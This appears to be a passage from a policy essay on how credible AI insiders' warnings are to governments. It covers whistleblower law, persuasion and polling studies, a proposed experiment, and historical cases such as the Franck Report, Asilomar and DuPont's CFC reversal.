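California has the most specific American law on warnings by AI developers' staff. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Large-scale developers may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people with the relevant authority inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

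The law gives much less protection to people who warn the public. Coxon predicted a disaster in a public post on X, without describing a specific danger at Anthropic. The law also does not list nonprofit evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so it would not clearly have covered the conversations that Balesni and Korbak believe led to their dismissal.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive goes further. Since August 2026 it has covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous channel for such reports. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But most of the researchers who build the leading models work in the United States.

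How well American federal law protects staff who warn depends heavily on whether their concern involves investors. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements did this. Staff at publicly traded companies have further protection if they report that their employer misled shareholders. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former staff who report AI dangers to the government, whether or not investors are affected.

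Protection makes warning less risky for employees, so each warning might become weaker evidence. Suppose that, without protection, an employee warns the government 10% of the time when a danger is grave and 1% of the time when it is not. A warning then multiplies an official's odds that the danger is grave by 10, raising her estimate from 10% to 53%. If protection increases the warning rates to 50% and 10%, a warning multiplies her odds by only 5, raising her estimate from 10% to 36%.

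In exchange, she hears about half of the grave dangers instead of a tenth. Silence also becomes more informative, lowering her estimate to about 6% instead of 9%. If two employees with independent evidence both warn her, their warnings together multiply her odds by 25, more than the single unprotected warning did.

A well-designed law can protect insiders without making their warnings less valuable as evidence. The threat of dismissal is a poor filter because it deters true warnings as well as false ones. California and the EU protect people who had reasonable grounds for what they reported, so someone who invents a danger still risks being punished. If protection raised the rate of warnings to 50% when the danger was grave but only to 2% when it was not, a single warning would multiply the official's odds of grave danger by 25 and raise her estimate to 74%.

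## What experiments and surveys show about who is believed

Real readers often don't follow the rules of probability as the officials in the invented examples so far have. Since at least 1951, psychologists have been testing how people treat speakers they suspect of bias. Most of these experiments measure whether people believe the speaker. They rarely measure whether the speaker's message makes people rely more on someone else's findings, which an insider warning would have to do to make a government risk assessment more credible.

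### Speakers who surprise their audience

In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal could be very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion* gives the usual explanation that people trust a speaker more when he has nothing to gain. The case for believing AI executives who call for restraint relies on the same effect.

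Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken ran an experiment on what audiences suspect about a speaker, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. It could make major changes and risk financial trouble, or make gradual ones and risk permanently polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech that favoured the environment. Some participants learned that he had past ties to industry, and others that he had ties to environmental interests. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either the company's workers or environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

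The lawyer's past could make participants suspect that he believed what he said but had a one-sided view of the facts (a knowledge bias). His audience could make them suspect that he knew better but was telling his listeners what they wanted to hear (a reporting bias). When his speech matched his environmental past, participants thought he was sincere but found him less persuasive than the lawyer with ties to industry. When his speech matched his audience's views, they thought he was insincere and were not persuaded either.

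Critics suspect AI insiders of both biases. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of a reporting bias when he calls its warnings a lobbying strategy. Others accept that Jacob Coxon was sincere but doubt that he knew enough to justify his fears, which is closer to suspecting a knowledge bias.

Wood lists nine studies, the earliest from 1942, in which speakers who said something unexpected generally seemed more honest and expert and persuaded more people. The effect did not always appear, and few of the researchers had checked what participants expected the speaker to say. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they had no expectations about. If that applies to AI, a warning that sounds self-serving may be no less persuasive than an anonymous one.

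Eagly, Wood and Chaiken also wrote their story so that participants would start out neutral, but many people already have opinions about AI. According to social judgement theory, which Wood discusses, people tend to reject a message very far from their own opinion. A legislator who finds the idea of human extinction absurd may conclude that a worried executive has lost his judgement, even if the warning seems to go against the executive's own interests.

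The effect of distrusting a speaker can also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that participants at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but became less sceptical of it over time because they tended to separate what they had read from where they had read it. Someone who dismissed an executive's warning might therefore be more worried months later without coming to trust the executive or any official tester.

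### Lessons from climate change

Climate campaigners often stress how many scientists agree, so research on their messages offers a rough parallel to an open letter with a thousand signatures. ScienceUpFirst's *a registered report megastudy* summarises an experiment on 13,000 Americans that compared widely cited messages. The most successful messages emphasised the scientific consensus that humans cause climate change and prepared readers for fake debates meant to undermine it. They changed what people believed but did not make them donate more to environmental causes.

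A donation is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer because it costs money. But it is a poor measure of support for a policy, since someone can vote for a carbon tax without giving anything to charity. The experiment shows that beliefs can change without a change in donations. It does not show whether voters who become more worried will back stricter rules.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts found that they disagree about the danger, which also weakens the parallel with climate messaging. A campaigner could truthfully say that many insiders are worried, but not that experts agree a catastrophe is coming. The successful climate messages also combined the consensus with advice about fake debates, so it is hard to know how much effect the consensus had on its own.

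NAAEE's *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science* summarises two studies by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012) on whether people thought scientists wanted to inform or persuade them. As the summary's title indicates, these perceptions affected whether people believed the science. *Controversy matters* describes an experiment in which the public thought a climate scientist intended to persuade them even when he only reported recent findings. This impression was stronger when he also argued for a solution.

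Even if AISI publishes only test results, some readers may assume that it is campaigning, perhaps especially if they read the results next to a letter in which developers' staff ask the government for something.

### Testing messages about AI

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested arguments for AI regulation on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

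All three men run AI companies, so the first round does not show how people respond to employees, or to someone who has resigned and given up shares. Carpenter and Cruz, who studied climate messages, found that a feeling of oneness with the source matters when the source shares the audience's politics, which may help explain the conservatives' reaction. But Musk had worked for President Trump in 2025, so a political connection was evidently not enough.

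For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious removed the three executives and told the story of the Hugging Face hack instead. Most participants had not heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

This fits the view that events matter more than words. However, Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, and it used no control group. It also changed other parts of the script, any of which might have helped. For example, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction.

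The public also knew about the hack partly because OpenAI had disclosed it, so participants who were unmoved by Altman's opinion accepted a story that came in part from his company. They may have found an admission about a past event easier to believe than a prediction.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Engagious's final recommendations include having the Department of Energy test AI systems. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". So people can want the government to test AI without believing in catastrophe or having much confidence that the government will do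 it well.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of which messages people find compelling, but it did not test who should deliver them. In October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

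This method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people. The researchers wanted to know what would make participants sign a petition or contact a representative, but did not observe whether anyone did either. The survey also took place before the 2026 hacks, which might have made the existential messages seem less abstract.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots. People can worry about something without searching for it, but search data records actual behavior, which most surveys don't.

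In March 2026, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

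Of the 89 people in the audience, 54 did not change their answer, 29 became more worried and 6 became less worried. People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their answers most, by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten who called themselves experts became more worried, and two became less worried.

Kestin and Soares calculate that this pattern is 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting model as it would be if people were equally likely to move either way. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it does not show that the arguments persuaded anyone, because there was no control group and people who had just spent an hour with the speaker may have felt some pressure to agree with him. They had also chosen to attend, and their starting estimate was far above the 16.2% average AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

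Soares also does not work for an AI developer. If his arguments did change people's minds, the experiment shows that an outsider can do so, but not whether an insider would have been more persuasive.

### Public worry and public trust in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

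Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll as showing that most Americans accept AI leaders' claim that their technology could destroy humanity. But people had also read about hacked companies, lost jobs and new data centres, and a poll taken once cannot show how much of their fear came from leaders such as Altman and Amodei.

In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Overall, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported that young people were suspicious of leading AI figures and executives.

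People who distrust AI executives might still believe their warnings, because warnings can seem to go against the executives' interests. Pollsters could check this by asking separately whether people believe executives' reassurances and whether they believe their warnings, since a single question about trustworthiness combines the two.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% also supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought the US government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. But the same survey found little confidence in either political party to manage AI. If that distrust extends to agencies that seem close to a party, CAISI could lose more public credibility by moving towards the White House than any insider could restore.

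An earlier survey suggests that many American voters would prefer someone other than their own government to manage the risks of advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts who should manage these risks. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations or NGOs. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. So less than a quarter of voters could have chosen national governments, which experts trusted more than voters did.

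*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people were more likely to support AI regulation if they trusted the government more, and less likely if they trusted AI companies more. These are correlations, and some third factor, such as general political outlook, may explain both.

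A company's endorsement may do little to make an official assessor more credible to the people keenest on regulation, because they tend to distrust companies. It might do more for people who trust AI companies and are wary of regulation. An average across the whole public could hide both reactions.

### What local officials thought

Officials differ from the public because judging evidence is part of their job. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

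The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one.

The second survey took place in May and June 2023, just as Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. But OpenAI had also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 since the first survey, and officials could try both themselves. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. They also surveyed a new sample each time, so they could not track any one official's views over time.

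In the survey, Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation. A Republican official might therefore be convinced by a warning about AI's dangers and still oppose a law that a Democrat would want.

Of the officials, 52% said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. We may not learn much from their answers about a national security official who has to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

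An older experiment gives some reason to think such an official would pay less attention to the speaker. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had people read a message from a likeable or unlikeable speaker who gave either two or six arguments. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more when they read six arguments, and the speaker's likeability made no difference to their opinions. An official who has to defend a decision may likewise concentrate on the evidence. But being likeable is different from being honest or well informed, and even a careful official needs to know whether a source is reliable when she cannot check its claims.

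Caviola and colleagues' experiment with local policymakers, described earlier, concerned their willingness to give warnings, so it cannot show whose warnings they believe.

### How to test the question directly

None of these studies varied whether insiders endorsed a government's assessment of AI. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning participants to read a warning from a developer's staff, an official test report, both, or neither.

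The figures from the invented example of the minister show what to look for.

| What participants read | Typical estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| The staff's warning | 30% |
| The official report | 60% |
| Both, if the warning does not change the report's weight | 85% |

As with the minister, the warning has made the report more credible if people who read both typically end up above 85%, and less credible if they end up below it. A researcher who compared only the last two groups would see the estimate rise from 60% to, say, 75% and could easily mistake this for a gain in credibility.

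Researchers should measure trust in the assessor separately. They could give all participants a second report from the same institute on an unrelated danger and see how much it changes their estimates. They should also include a version in which the official report is reassuring.

Who gives the warning should also vary. Each participant could read the same warning from one of three people, a chief executive, a researcher who gave up shares to resign, or an academic with no ties to the industry. If the academic's warning has just as much effect, being an insider adds nothing. Some participants should also learn that the insider and the institute relied on the same evidence, to see whether people count it twice.

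Such an experiment would need many participants. To find out whether a warning changes the weight of a report, researchers have to compare the report's effect on belief with and without the warning, and each estimate has its own sampling error. With four equal groups, the margin of error for this comparison is twice that for the warning's average effect on belief. If 400 participants were enough to detect that average effect, detecting a change of the same size in the report's weight would take about 1,600, and detecting one half as large would take about 6,400.

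Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but probably not that many officials, since Hatz and colleagues had about 500 officials in each survey. Researchers could instead ask each official to judge several short cases, with and without a warning. Comparing each official's answers with one another would remove much of the variation between people.

Researchers would also need to observe what officials do. For example, they could send a real AISI report to legislators' offices, enclose a letter from developers' staff with a random half of the copies, and count how many offices in each group asked the institute for a briefing.

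## What happened when insiders of other technologies warned

Nobody has run such an experiment, but insiders of other technologies have warned governments before. Physicists who built the atomic bomb, biologists who first spliced genes and the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer called for limits on their own work or products. Governments acted after most of these warnings, though usually for other reasons as well.

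### A secret warning about the atomic bomb

In June 1945, seven scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the US government about how to use the atomic bomb, which their University of Chicago laboratory had helped to develop. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium could preserve the American monopoly for more than a few years. The scientists thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. If the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, they wrote, it would set off an arms race and lose the trust it needed to negotiate an end to one. They wanted to show the bomb to representatives of other nations first, in a desert or on a barren island.

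Their report was secret, so they were warning officials, not the public. Franck took it to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the scientists' report. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, had attached a note complaining that its authors ignored the lives the bomb might save.

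The government already had its own assessment from Stimson's Interim Committee, a group of top officials and scientists, which had concluded that the monopoly could not last long. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* recounts that the committee put the American lead over the Soviet Union in bomb-making facilities at three to ten years. That was close to what Franck's group expected. But the committee had rejected a demonstration because the bomb might fail, or the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. Stimson could therefore have believed everything Franck's group wrote about an arms race and still have ordered the attack.

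He could also have found other insiders who supported it. The committee's four scientific advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Compton himself, knew at least as much about the bomb as Franck did. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists were divided, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised, a disclaimer similar to one Franck's group had made.

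The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so both the scientists and the committee had forecast well. President Truman apparently believed neither the scientists' warning nor the committee's official assessment, even though the two agreed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) reports that in October 1945 he told Oppenheimer he thought the Soviets would never develop a bomb.

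Franck's group does not seem to have suffered much for its report, though its members came under suspicion. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight* records that in July Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, asked for "particular vigilance" over one of them, Leo Szilard. That month scientists were signing Szilard's petition against using the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on published terms. It collected 136 signatures at two sites, but neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima.

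### The scientists go public

After the war the scientists could speak in public, and they soon had a bill to oppose. On 3 October 1945, Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have let military officers run the new atomic energy commission in some circumstances. Scientists could also have faced prison and fines of up to $100,000 for sharing atomic information. The bill's House sponsor allowed one day of hearings, at which Groves and other supporters testified.

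Szilard and others went to Washington to object to the May-Johnson bill, and won a second day of hearings. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how groups such as the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation, then backed them. One of Truman's senior aides advised him that a good bill would draw on scientific expertise, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill. In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put civilians in charge of atomic energy. Truman signed the final version in August 1946.

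The campaign worked where the Franck Report had failed, perhaps partly because people no longer had to take the scientists' word for what the bomb could do. The scientists were also now arguing about peacetime research, on which they had much more authority than on how to win a war.

But the scientists' warnings also served their own interests. They wanted to publish freely and work without guards, and the bill would have stopped them. They also had some bargaining power, because the government still needed people who could build bombs and many of them were leaving. TIME's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world* reported the chemist Harold Urey's remark that men were going where they could work "with less heckling". A legislator who didn't care about the scientists' fears could still have wanted to keep them from leaving.

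Others besides the scientists had their own reasons to oppose the May-Johnson bill. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, calls the scientists "a formidable lobby", but also describes McMahon as a first-term senator who saw a chance to make his name. Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a parliamentary manoeuvre to delay the bill, according to a Department of Energy history of the bomb project.

The scientists' influence did not last. In February 1946, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein writes that Groves himself was not very worried about the spies, but that the leak badly hurt opponents of secrecy. By April, McMahon's committee had added a formal role for the military and a strict secrecy clause. The House then added FBI background checks and raised the maximum penalty for atomic espionage to death. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian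 control, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

The Franck Report's central warning, that only international control could prevent an arms race, had meanwhile become official policy. Oppenheimer was the technical adviser to the State Department panel that produced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March 1946. The report accepted that the American monopoly would "inevitably disappear" and proposed a United Nations authority to control the world's uranium. Washington presented a modified plan in June, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspections and the United States would not give up its bombs first. The insiders had shaped their own government's assessment of the risk, but that did little to persuade a rival government to act on it.

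### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science*. According to TIME's *Doomsday*, they were most worried about experiments that used animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The scientists admitted that they had little data and that the danger was possible rather than proven. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.

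Several of these scientists worked on recombinant DNA themselves, so by pausing they risked losing a discovery to a rival who ignored the letter. The halt covered only some experiments, though, and lasted about seven months. In November 1974, while it was in force, Stanford University applied for a patent on basic techniques that two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The patent application shows that Stanford expected the work to be valuable, but that does not contradict the letter, which had asked only for a temporary pause.

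About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to lift the halt. Lawyers also took part, and 16 journalists covered the meeting. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict guidelines. They sent their recommendations to an NIH committee, which issued federal guidelines in July 1976 (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*).

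That was two years after the letter, which is fast for a danger nobody had observed. The warning very probably deserves much of the credit, because the scientists had asked for almost exactly this process. But it was also easy for the government to agree. The NIH could attach conditions to its own grants without waiting for Congress, and there was hardly any industry yet to object. The scientists wanted rules that would let them continue their work, so officials did not have to choose between safety and research.

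Critics object that the scientists kept control of the rules. Scientists called the halt, organised the meeting that ended it and advised the committee that wrote the guidelines. The NIH also funded the research it was regulating. People outside the field had little say in whether the work should happen, since the main question at Asilomar was how to resume it safely. The guidelines applied to research at institutions with NIH funding, so companies could choose whether to follow them.

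This criticism resembles the charge of regulatory capture against AI developers, but the biologists began by restricting themselves. Their defenders saw this as evidence that scientists could govern their own work responsibly.

The criticism matters more for judging how far a reader could rely on the official assessment. In 1976, the biologists and the NIH both saw a danger that strict precautions could contain, but a legislator should not have counted these as two independent opinions, because the NIH had largely started from the biologists' advice. The biologists' warning was some evidence of danger, since they had reasons to play the danger down. Their assurance that guidelines would make the work safe was weaker evidence, because they wanted to resume the work.

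The disasters the scientists had feared did not happen, and the NIH later relaxed its rules. That does not make the warning foolish, because they had said they were unsure. Even so, Paul Berg, the letter's first author, ended up at the centre of a national controversy. In a 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations, he said calling for a halt had been right at the time, but he did not know what he would do "if I had to do it over again". Caviola and colleagues' experiments on crying wolf suggest a possible reason for his hesitation: people tend to judge a warning more harshly when no disaster follows.

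### DuPont changes sides

The chemical company DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), resisted regulation of the chemicals for more than a decade. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked for a delay of two or three years before any regulation and warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs.

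*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces what happened next. American customers turned against spray cans with CFCs, and the government banned most of them in 1978. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted.

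In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to study what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. DuPont endorsed international limits that September, three months before formal treaty negotiations began. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their production of certain CFCs by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993).

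DuPont was still far from agreeing with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA officials said in 1986 that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere, while DuPont proposed holding production at its existing level. In 1987 the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to the Greenpeace case study *Du Pont*.

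DuPont changed its position in March 1988, when an official scientific review, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only industry member. He and Steed told their managers that CFC production would have to end almost completely for the ozone layer to recover. Within a week, the company announced that it would phase them out.

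DuPont credited the science for its decision, and one of its representatives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made the important choice two years earlier, when it had several commercial reasons to change course. Its two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. At five times the price, selling half as much would still bring in two and a half times the revenue, although substitutes also cost more to make. But customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

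Steed also believed that the United States would inevitably impose strict rules unless the industry took decisive action to prevent them. A treaty would bind foreign competitors too, unlike the American ban on CFC spray cans. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted to exploit it. DuPont did have something to gain, but it had not made a breakthrough. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that in 1988 company officials still put substitutes for key uses at least five years away.

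Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty would have failed if political pressure, scientific knowledge or commercial incentives had been missing. Other scholars give more of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who influenced both the US government and DuPont. The two accounts are compatible, because the ozone hole made regulation more likely, which made substitutes more profitable.

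DuPont's support added little to the evidence that CFCs were dangerous, most of which came from scientists outside the company. In 1988 the official assessment changed the company's position. Governments learned much more from DuPont about whether the world could do without CFCs. They had heard for years that replacing CFCs would be ruinous, a claim regulators could not easily check. Once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, the argument for a phase-out became much stronger. The head of the EPA called DuPont's 1988 announcement an "unmistakable signal" that alternatives could be available soon. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

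Officials had good reason to believe DuPont could make CFC substitutes, even though it had a profit motive, because it would have had trouble selling customers on substitutes it couldn't supply. They had less reason to trust its advice on which substitutes to allow. When environmental groups proposed banning many of DuPont's replacements because they also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did, the company told Congress to be sceptical of alternatives. Congress used DuPont's support but still restricted the company's replacements and taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs.

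### Companies that knew and denied it

The California report on AI policy noted that tobacco companies and ExxonMobil publicly cast doubt on dangers their own researchers had found.

The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, despite the tobacco companies' denials. In the 1990s, lawsuits and leaks made public millions of pages of the companies' internal documents. By then the documents could add little to the medical evidence, but they changed how officials judged the companies. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, relied heavily on them when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

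Exxon's documents have been less decisive. Journalists published many of them in 2015, long after most governments had accepted that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. Several states sued the company, but New York lost its case in 2019, when a judge found the state had not proved that Exxon misled investors.

These cases suggest comparing what insiders say in public with what they write in private. Franck's group predicted an arms race in a secret report months before the atomic scientists had a public audience. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a censored version in May 1946, which let readers see that the scientists had held these fears before they began campaigning. DuPont's internal study in 1986 likewise supported the limits the company asked for in public, although DuPont also stood to profit.

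If insiders say the same thing in private as in public, that is good evidence that they are sincere, but they may still be mistaken. The biologists were sincere too, and the harm they feared did not appear.

### The warnings nobody remembers

These cases are all famous, so they are a poor guide to how often insiders are right. People remember the Franck Report because of Hiroshima and the arms race that followed, and few would have heard of it if the Soviet Union had taken 30 years to build a bomb. Asilomar is remembered because it produced federal rules, even though the disaster never happened. History books are unlikely to mention an engineer who wrongly predicted that a new chemical would poison a city, or one who predicted it correctly in a memo that her company threw away.

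Suppose insiders have given 40 grave warnings about new technologies and 10 of them, or 25%, were correct. If historians write about nine of the correct warnings and six of the 30 mistaken ones, a reader of their books will find that insiders were right in nine of 15 cases, or 60%.

The bias can also make insider warnings look less valuable than they are, if the forgotten ones were right more often than the famous ones. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, later said that writing to Washington had felt like being "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". He had kept a copy of the report and founded a magazine in which to print it. Most people whose employers ignore them have neither a copy nor a magazine, so their warnings are less likely to be remembered.

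## What governments did after the warnings of 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, governments set up institutes to test AI models, held summits, and wrote or repealed rules, often soon after insiders had warned them. They usually had other reasons as well, as governments did when they acted on the atomic bomb and CFCs.

### How to judge a warning's influence

If officials made a decision before the insiders spoke, the warning did not cause it, though it may have changed what they did next. If the decision came after the warning, the dates are much weaker evidence that the warning caused it, especially in 2023, when a great deal happened within a few months.

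What officials said and wrote is better evidence, but politicians also quote warnings to defend decisions they would have made anyway. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 30% chance that a warning influenced a decision. She expects officials to cite the warning 80% of the time if it influenced the decision and 40% if it did not. If they cite it, her estimate rises only to 46%. A private memo from before the decision would be stronger evidence, because its writer was not trying to persuade the public.

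The main rival explanations are lobbying, competition with China and the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Comparing cases helps to separate them. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Eight years later, after millions of people had used ChatGPT, a senator read that sentence back to him at a hearing. ChatGPT also alarmed officials for reasons unrelated to extinction. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked it over privacy and the safety of children. ChatGPT probably explains why governments turned to AI when they did, while the warnings help to explain why some of them studied the loss of human control as well as privacy.

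Whether a policy lasted also matters, because one that the next government drops may have depended on a few people's opinions. But officials who do nothing may still believe the warning. The essay *Risk Awareness Moments* argues that governments can fully understand an extreme risk and still fail to act, for example because strong enough measures are too hard to put in place.

### Altman asks the Senate for regulation

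On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for AI models above a certain capability level. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

The senators heard less about the danger itself. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read Altman's 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but still did not mention extinction.

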